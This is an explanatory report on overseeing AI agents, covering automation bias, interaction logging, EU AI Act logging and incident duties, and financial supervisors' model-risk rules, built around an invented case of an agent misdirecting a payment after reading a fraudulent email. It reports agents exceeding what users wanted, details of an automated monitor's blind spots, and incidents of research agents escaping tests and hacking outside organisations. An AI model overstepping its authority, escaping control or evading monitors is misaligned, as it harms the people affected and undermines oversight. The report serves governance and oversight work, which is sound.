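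These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which the AI was wrong 120 times. The readers gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those cases, or 78%, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without AI. The AI turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times, so most of the 78% is not evidence of automation bias. Similarly, if the purchasing company's reviewers miss 30% of planted errors, the company cannot blame the agent without knowing how many they missed when people prepared the payments.

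The setting also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the other nine used online workers with little stake in the answer. A company therefore cannot use a detection rate from the literature to defend or excuse its reviewers, and has to test them itself.

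Showing the clerk the agent's reasons might not have helped much. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The review also notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Displaying the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side seems more promising than adding the agent's reasoning, because it would make the check easier.

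### Logging the interaction between people and AI

Ordinary logs cover little of what these experiments measured. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 proposal, argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. Logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors can miss these. It proposes a minimum set of additional records, applied here to the licence case:

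| Record | Example in the licence case |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The second agent passes the decision to the clerk |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The company's policy describes an agent that prepares payments, but in practice the agent also chooses the account |
| Oversight checkpoints | The approval request, what the screen displayed and the clerk's decision |
| Repair episodes | The clerk questions an invoice, and the agent corrects it |
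| Grounding signals | Signs that the clerk and the agent meant the same account by "the supplier's account" |
| Final decision ownership | Who settled which account to pay |

The second row could be the most useful. If the company believed that its agent only prepared payments, it may have given the clerk a screen designed to catch wrong amounts rather than wrong accounts.

The proposal argues that ordinary logs are not enough for high-risk systems to meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, and finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, which covers human oversight. Both treat ordinary logs as poor evidence of oversight, whichever article applies.

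The proposal illustrates its records with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada chatbot case, so it does not establish how much they would cost or whether they would help investigators reach better conclusions. The records would help investigators check whether the clerk saw the account number and could refuse the request. But a checkpoint marked "reviewed" is no better evidence of oversight than one marked "approved" if the clerk did not read the request. Keeping detailed records of how employees work is also a form of surveillance, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose workers' actions to developers and auditors who don't need to see them.

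### Should anyone rely on human approval?

Some officials doubt that better records of approval would solve the problem. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned the "human in the loop" as a way to govern AI and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February also record members noting that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents.

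Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a system does automatically, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are when they need to take over. A clerk who has approved agents' payments for two years may no longer know what a supplier's normal invoice looks like. Much of the evidence for this loss of skill comes from uses of AI and automation other than agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with agents made no difference, which does not support the claim, but their sample was too small to rule it out.

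Mitchell and her co-authors want to keep oversight and improve it. They want developers to add pauses at important points and help reviewers keep track of what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, preserve their expertise and train them to recognise fatigue. The purchasing company could run a seeded test before and after such changes to see whether they work.

A common response to approval fatigue is to ask people only about risky actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps and checking them later, and requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones such as payments, deletions and permission changes. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session, but even then they missed about five in six. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 prompts blocked no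 more of the unrequested actions than people who received 18.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as risky. A rule based on payment size might have let the €18,400 through as a routine renewal under the limit. Requiring a call to the supplier's known phone number before the first payment to any new account would have worked better, because the clerk would have had a specific check to make and the call would have left a record.

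Automated monitors aren't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's test one did far better than people. Auto mode, in which a second model checks tool calls before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised detection only to 89.6%. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was extending the auto mode default to most of its Claude apps on several plans, so it is becoming less common for people to approve each action.

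The monitor did less well on actions that were harder to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. That version missed 17% of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

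This weakness could matter in the licence case. Anthropic gives its monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent nor a malicious document can influence it. A monitor built this way would receive the manager's request for a renewal and the agent's call to pay account 4471, but not the email that supplied the account number. It might block the payment because the manager never named the account, or allow it because the manager did ask for a renewal. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. A company that relies on a monitor should also test it with planted errors and keep records of who chose its rules.

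If somebody is accountable for outcomes, as the officials suggested, nobody has to establish what a clerk noticed in four seconds. A head of procurement who had to answer for every misdirected payment would have a reason to fix the approval screen, restrict new accounts and test the reviewers. It would also be harder to blame the clerk for a badly designed process. But accountability takes effect after the loss, and outcomes are a poor measure of controls when serious harm is rare, because a company that has never paid a fraudster may just not have received a convincing email yet.

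## What the EU AI Act requires organisations to keep and report

The EU AI Act will require some companies to set up human oversight and record-keeping before anything goes wrong. Most of these duties cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws.

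According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system with an Annex III use that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody modifies them.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classifies a system by its intended use. How independently an agent acts, or how much money it can spend, makes no difference by itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows two routes to high-risk status in Article 6:

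- **Regulated products.** The system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.
- **Listed uses.** The system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

A provider can argue that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It might only perform a narrow procedural task, for example, or prepare material for a person to assess. The provider must document this reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system and show the reasoning to authorities on request. The exception never covers systems that profile people.

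The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk by either route. Annex III does not list licence renewals or supplier payments, and the Omnibus clarified that a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency and has no bearing on safety. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, and must consider how autonomously a system acts when deciding whether to add one. But a new use must fall within one of the existing areas and threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, so the Commission could not add supplier payments just because of a wave of frauds.

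Some lighter duties may still apply. Companies that provide or use AI have to support their staff's understanding of it, which Lewis Silkin says in practice means documenting training. Since August 2026, people have had a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, which could matter if the agent emails the supplier's staff. Neither duty would have produced a record of the €18,400 payment.

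Using the agent for a different purpose could bring the company under the high-risk rules. If it used the agent to sort job applications, Article 25 would treat the company as the provider, with the provider's duties on top of its own as deployer. The original provider would have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Annex III also covers AI that evaluates workers' performance, so a tool that scored the clerks on their approvals could be high-risk even though the agent they supervise is not.

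Suppose the company buys a ready-made hiring agent in 2028 that reads applications and draws up a shortlist. Annex III lists this use, and ranking applicants almost certainly involves profiling, so the exception would not apply.

### Logging built into the system

The provider has to build in automatic logging that works throughout the system's lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, on its website about the Act, gives three purposes for the logs:

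| Purpose in Article 12 | What it might require of the hiring agent's logs |
|---|---|
| Identify situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification | Sudden changes in rejection rates; a change of model version |
| Support the provider's monitoring after sale | Errors, by version and type of vacancy |
| Let the deployer monitor the system in use | Which applications the agent processed and what it recommended |

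A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment of the system and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the provider later gave the hiring agent a tool for sending rejections without review, that could qualify.

The three purposes do not include tracing an action to a person, so the hiring agent's logs could serve all of them without identifying the manager who asked for the shortlist or the person who approved it.

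Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

### Oversight built into the system

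Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
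- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

The system must give people these abilities, so a provider can comply even if a particular reviewer never uses them. A shortlist screen with a clear "reject" button and the reasons for each ranking might meet several items on the list, but whether the reviewer reads the reasons depends on the deployer.

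The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Investigators should obtain the version in force at the time of an incident. If the provider's instructions called for the company to check every rejected application and nobody did, it is much easier to identify where the failure occurred.

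### How long to keep the records

Article 19 requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Providers must keep their other documents for much longer.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months |
| Technical documentation, quality management records, declaration of conformity | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |

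Organisations must keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period. In the licence case, six months would have been enough because the company noticed the fraud after six weeks. But a job applicant might not suspect discrimination until a year later, when somebody else's lawsuit makes the news. By then, the logs of how the hiring agent ranked this applicant might be gone, although the technical documentation would still describe how it was supposed to rank people.

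Companies must keep only the logs under their control, which matters because agents depend on several suppliers. If the hiring agent runs on its provider's servers, the deployer may control very few logs. The model may come from another company, which might delete prompts after 30 days. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to secure longer retention, or it could store the prompts and responses itself.

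### Duties of the company using the system

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to individuals with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so naming a department is not enough. The Act doesn't explicitly require a list of their names, but a company without one would struggle to show whom it had assigned or how it had trained them.

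The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to believe that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. Before introducing a high-risk system at work, a company must tell the affected employees and their representatives.

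Certain deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system, and update the assessment if circumstances change. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments until January 15, 2027. Deployers will have to use the final template and send the results to the authority. The assessments could be valuable after an incident because they record which harms the deployer expected and how it planned to address them.

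### What authorities can ask for

An authority can make a reasoned request for the information it needs to check a high-risk system's compliance. Under Article 21, the provider must then supply the documentation, in a language the authority can easily understand, and give access to any automatically generated logs the provider controls. The authority must treat what it receives as confidential. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate.

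Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities full access, remotely where appropriate, to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This access is most useful for finding a fault in design or training. An authority would still need the logs to learn what the hiring agent did with one application.

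Which authority supervises an AI system may also depend on who developed its underlying model. According to Orrick, the Omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring agent that OpenAI sold based on its own model, but a national authority would normally supervise a similar agent that an independent firm built on that model.

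Article 72 requires the provider to have a system for collecting and analysing performance data after the sale, throughout the product's life, including data on interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Some of this data comes from deployers. If five companies each notice one strange shortlist, the provider may be the only one able to see a pattern.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act sets no log format and doesn't specifically require organisations to keep an agent's transcripts, full tool-call arguments or saved approval screens. The closest requirement is a general one for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

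The Act also doesn't explicitly require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might argue that this extends to logs, though the article doesn't mention them. Even then, it wouldn't cover changes made by the company itself.

Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum detection rate and requires no test with planted errors. A company could run such a test to help show that its oversight is effective, but the Act does not define a passing result.

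Vendors often don't separate these requirements from good practice. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, says the real test of compliance is whether a company can quickly reconstruct and defend every AI decision. *Immutable Logging*, a vendor's documentation page, correctly describes Article 12 as requiring automatic logs, but then moves straight to write-once storage and hash chains as though the article required them too.

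Such features can still be worth buying, but a buyer who is told that "the AI Act requires" one should ask which article and paragraph requires it, and check whether that rule covers the buyer's system.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the harms in the table. The deadlines come from the unofficial copy of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

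| Harm | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Each period is a maximum, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Within that period, the provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause.

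A provider therefore has to report long before it can finish the replays needed to support a causal claim. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. After reporting, it must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

The deployer also has reporting duties. If the company discovered that its hiring agent had been rejecting women because of their sex, it would have to inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it could not reach the provider, Article 73 would apply to the company instead of the provider.

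Under Article 73, the provider of an Annex III system has to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on that provider. The same applies to AI in medical devices.

The misdirected licence payment would probably not be reportable, because the purchasing agent is not high-risk. Even for a high-risk system, it's unclear whether the theft of €18,400 would count as "serious harm to property".

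The start date for Article 73 is confusing. The unofficial site gives August 2, 2026, whereas artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows the postponed dates for logging. This is probably because the Omnibus postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets most duties for them, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But a duty to report on high-risk systems can have little effect before the rules that define them apply, so providers will probably not have to file reports under Article 73 until December 2027.

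### The ban on altering the system

While investigating an incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This is the Act's clearest protection for incident evidence. For an agent, this rule could cover switching to a new model version, rewriting the standing instructions or clearing the agent's saved notes. Replaying the incident on a copy should be safe if the original stays unchanged.

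The ban could conflict with the need to limit the damage. Article 20 requires a provider to correct a non-compliant system immediately, and the provider can't let an agent keep rejecting applicants unlawfully until an investigation is finished. In practice, the provider should stop the agent, save a copy of everything that might change, send the authority a short initial report describing the planned fix, and then make the fix. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission to proceed.

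Even stopping an agent can destroy evidence. OpenClaw, for example, deletes old runtime logs when it restarts. The wording applies to investigations by the provider, so it doesn't clearly stop a deployer from clearing the agent's memory. It also refers to altering "the AI system", and a court would have to decide whether that includes deleting a log stored elsewhere. The six-month retention rule would protect many of these logs anyway.

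### The draft guidance and reporting form

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form on September 26, 2025, and accepted comments until November 7 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the final version, so companies should treat both the guidance and the form as drafts.

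According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the serious harms. An agent that pays the wrong supplier can therefore malfunction without causing a serious incident.

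The form is the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*.

| Part of the form | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Administration | Receiving authority; dates of the incident, its detection and the report; initial, follow-up or final report; type of harm |
| Submitter | Contact details; whether the submitter is the provider, the deployer or somebody else; reports already made under other laws |
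| System | EU registration number; description and intended purpose; software version |
| Incident | What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause; number of users affected; remedial actions |
| Provider's analysis | Early findings and planned investigations; root causes; whether the risk assessment is still adequate |

The form has separate fields for the date somebody detected the incident and the date the "manufacturer" became aware that it was reportable. A provider might detect a fault on Monday and take ten days to decide that the fault is reportable. The Act's deadline runs from awareness of the serious incident, so an authority should compare the two dates and ask what happened in between.

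The form has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, but none for an agent's underlying model, the tools the agent could use or the people assigned to oversee it. A provider could describe these in the free-text fields but isn't prompted to. The form also has no field for recording which logs survive or where they are.

The person who signs the form affirms only that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. Submitting it does not mean that the provider considers the contents complete or accurate, or accepts that its system caused the harm. A filed report is therefore good evidence of what the provider told the authority on a given date, but much weaker evidence of what the agent did.

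### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

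The details come from a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to demonstrate compliance. Its deadlines for reporting infrastructure disruption, death and other serious harm match those in Article 73. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. The provider then updates its report every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

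The Commission published a separate form for these incidents in November 2025. It asks for much more of what a reconstruction needs:

- **In the initial report:** the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities.
- **By the final report:** an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed, along with related patterns such as near misses.

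Providers report what they know on the form and note what is missing. As with the form for high-risk systems, submitting it is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal criticises the form because, unlike the one for high-risk systems, it has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. The code also requires providers to have tracking in place before an incident.

### Whether the duty covers a model that escapes from a test

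In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. They conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in similar cases.

Article 55 applies to a model only once its provider has placed it on the market, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to a research model it had never released. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this seems to mean planned trials, so an accidental escape probably wouldn't count.

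As a result, the Act could require less reporting about the models a company understands least. A provider can still choose to report, as OpenAI did, and an authority can still ask questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It said the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes.

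By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Reporting rules can't help if nobody notices the incident. In the German case, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki, and outside researchers found out before OpenAI or the AI Office did. Providers also write their own reports. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

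### The draft standards for logging

Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of what the Act leaves open. Two cover logging, and a third covers human oversight.

| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging in AI systems, internationally | Final draft by June 2026; European publication planned for June 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging to meet the AI Act | Open for comment from May 28, 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
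| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft available from September 2026 |

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither logging standard was final. The international standard provides the technical foundation, which the European one connects to the Act's requirements. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, still labels the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The oversight standard is at an earlier stage, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

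*Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the European standards body CEN, describes ISO/IEC 24970 as common logging capabilities and requirements with a supporting information model, for use alongside a risk management system. However, the German engineering association VDE notes that the logging component imposes no fixed schema and can be software, hardware or a mixture. Two products could therefore follow the standard and still produce logs that an investigator can't easily combine.

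The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more specific about the purpose of logging. Under it, traceability for Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The purchasing agent that paid the fraudster might pass both checks, because it could have been the right version doing the kind of work it was sold for.

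Some of the draft's other provisions would help investigators more:

- **Missing events.** An "event" includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If a company's process requires a person to approve every shortlist, the absence of an approval could be something to log.
- **Longer retention.** If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider has to plan for logs to last until somebody can identify the harm and trace its source. This could mean much longer than six months.
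- **Regular review.** Providers have to keep reassessing which events to log.

The draft also includes requirements for protecting logs, so a provider that follows it may have to do more to guard against tampering than the Act explicitly requires. The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than being unchanged. A supplier that promises "log integrity" should explain which meaning it intends.

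The draft does not appear to focus on agents. Its general examples of events include sensor readings, alarm states, processor use and changes in accuracy, but not tool calls or handovers between agents. It also counts property damage as harm only if the damage can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, whereas Article 73 treats serious harm to property as reportable in its own right. A provider that followed the draft strictly when choosing which events to log might lack the records it needs to explain an incident that seriously damaged property.

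If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities will assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Until then, following a draft gives no such presumption. CEN warns that the draft may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

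Even a full presumption would concern the product's design. If the hiring agent's provider followed the standard but the company switched off logging in March, the presumption could help the provider defend its product, but it would not help the company explain why it had no record of the applicants the agent rejected that month.

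## What financial supervisors and other governments ask for

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover the purchasing agent. But financial supervisors oversee whole firms, so if the purchasing company were a bank or a broker, its supervisor could ask about any agent it ran, including one that only renews licences.

Financial supervisors and other governments publish binding rules, supervisory expectations, voluntary guidance and proposals, which differ in force. An authority can punish a company for breaking a binding rule. A supervisory expectation isn't a law, but the supervisor judges firms against it and can press them to change. Companies can ignore voluntary guidance without penalty, though a court or a customer might treat it as a measure of reasonable care. Proposals have no force until they are adopted.

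### An inventory of the models in use

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) sets out how they should manage the risks of the models they use. The guideline is a supervisory expectation that takes effect on May 1, 2027. It is based on principles and doesn't prohibit any particular type of model, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*.

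OSFI defines a model broadly, as something that processes data with statistical or other techniques, including machine learning, to produce results the business can use. This definition fits the language model inside an agent better than the whole agent, which also has a harness, tools and permissions. But OSFI lists autonomous decision-making among the challenges that monitoring should address, so a bank would struggle to argue that its agents fall outside the guideline.

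OSFI expects banks to search the whole organisation regularly for models, including those from vendors. An agent that the procurement department bought would count even if the bank's model specialists had never heard of it. For every model, the bank should record at least six facts: an identifier, a name and description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer, and whether the model came from inside or outside the bank. If the risk is more than negligible, OSFI expects eleven more items. The table uses invented entries to show some of the items that would help most after the licence fraud.

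| Inventory field | Entry for the purchasing agent | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of procurement | Who was responsible for monitoring and documentation |
| Version and deployment date | Version 3.2, February 1 | Whether the system changed shortly before the payment |
| Approved uses | Renewing licences and paying accounts in the supplier database | Whether the payment was within what the bank had approved |
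| Limitations | Cannot verify new bank details | Whether the bank knew about the weakness |
| Dependencies | Second agent, mailbox, supplier database, payment tool | Where to look for more records |
| Reviewer and approver | Model risk team; risk committee | Who examined the agent and who accepted its risks |
| Last and next review | January 15; July 15 | Whether a review was overdue |

The payment was under the manager's €20,000 limit, but the inventory's entry for approved uses would show that the bank had never approved the agent to pay accounts outside the supplier database, such as account 4471. The inventory would not show which email the agent read or where the money went, because it records only the bank's decisions about the agent.

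A bank could decide that a purchasing agent carries negligible risk and keep only the six basic facts. OSFI expects the bank to have a robust process for approving and tracking such exemptions, and to rate a model again when its use changes materially. Suppose the agent originally drafted renewal requests for a person to enter, and somebody later connected it to the payment tool. If the inventory still listed it as a negligible-risk drafting tool on the day of the fraud, the entry would be good evidence that the bank had not kept track of how the agent was being used.

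### Records of reviews, approvals and changes

OSFI expects documentation at every stage of a model's life. The owner explains why the bank needs the model and how people will use its output. Someone independent of the developers, either another team in the bank or an outsider, then checks whether the model works as intended. The bank should document the findings and what it did about them. Finally, a person or committee decides whether to approve the model.

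The approver can accept a model with known weaknesses if other controls compensate for them, or if the people involved justify using it anyway. Suppose the reviewer warned that the purchasing agent accepted new bank details sent by email, and the committee approved it because a clerk would check every payment. The approval document would show that the bank was relying on the clerk to stop this kind of fraud. OSFI could reasonably ask how the bank knew that the clerk's checks worked, and a seeded test would be much better evidence than the clerk's job description.

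The bank also could not use the clerk as a reason to examine the agent less carefully. OSFI distinguishes inherent risk, which a model poses before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. Inherent risk should determine how thoroughly the bank reviews the model, how often it monitors the model and how senior the approver has to be. A model's level of autonomy is one factor in the rating. Using inherent risk is sensible for agents, since banks might otherwise rate almost any agent as safe by adding an approval button.

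Once the model is in use, the bank should track changes in its performance, its use, its input data and the outside services it depends on, including version updates. A modification should prompt a new review. This could be demanding for an agent built on a hosted model, because the provider may update the model while the bank's own software stays the same. The bank has to decide in advance which changes are large enough to matter, and plan for the model failing.

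OSFI also expects banks to keep a retired model and its documentation as a benchmark or fallback, for a period the bank chooses. This could let investigators replay an incident months later. But a bank that rents access to a model has no copy to keep, so it would need an agreement with the provider to get the old version back.

Under OSFI's guideline, institutions should be able to provide evidence that they have the structure and resources for sound governance. A written policy would not be enough if the team responsible for it had one employee and a backlog of 200 models. But OSFI doesn't specifically ask for a record of each tool call, so a bank could probably keep everything on its list and still be unable to reconstruct the €18,400 payment.

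Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines with similar expectations on October 7, 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they cover every financial institution and every kind of AI. Firms have to assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage these risks throughout a system's life and cover third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk. The guidelines take effect a year after being issued, and firms may phase them in.

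### Supervising the work that agents do

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110, which is binding, requires each firm to supervise its business through a system that is reasonably designed and tailored to that business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) states that FINRA's rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A firm must therefore still supervise a task it gives to an AI agent. Depending on the task, rules on communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing may also apply.

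The report's advice on AI has much less force than the rule. FINRA intends the report as a library of information for firms, and it presents most of the AI practices as things they "may want to consider". These include:

- storing logs of prompts and outputs
- recording which model version the firm used, and when
- having people review outputs and check regularly for errors and bias
- monitoring which systems an agent can access and how it handles data
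- tracking an agent's actions and decisions
- deciding where a person should oversee the agent.

FINRA warned that agents may exceed the authority their users intended to give them, and that reasoning over many steps can make results hard to trace. It didn't tell firms how to solve either problem or how long to keep prompts.

The faults FINRA found in firms' monitoring for manipulative trading give brokers a better idea of what it considers poor supervision. These findings are not about agents, but they would easily apply to supervising them. FINRA criticised procedures that didn't identify who was responsible for monitoring, what steps they should take or how to escalate a problem. It also criticised firms for reviewing alerts late, giving reviewers too little training or too few resources, and failing to document what the reviews found. Some firms had not checked whether their alert thresholds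 still suited their business.

A broker could have a complete log of its agent's tool calls and still have all of these faults. If nobody had read the log, it would help investigators after the fraud but would be poor evidence of supervision before it. The broker would have better evidence if it could show that a particular employee reviewed the alert about a new account number on the day it appeared, and what that employee concluded.

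A firm still needs these records if it uses a second model to watch the agent. FINRA suggests that when a firm relies on generative AI in its supervisory system, its procedures address whether the model is reliable and accurate. A broker that replaced the clerk with an automated monitor would therefore need to test the monitor.

FINRA was more specific a year later. In its 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026, it suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, store detailed activity logs, and make clear who can shut an agent down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of the year before. But in the earlier report, the most common use was summarising documents and extracting information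 from them, so agents that can make payments are probably still rare among brokers.

If a broker followed this advice, its purchasing agent could prepare the €18,400 payment but not send it. An employee would have to enter it in the payment system. The employee would then have a better chance of noticing the new account, but might still copy the number from the agent's request if in a hurry. A broker that lets an agent make payments doesn't break a rule just by ignoring the advice, but it would have to explain why its supervisory system was reasonably designed without this restriction.

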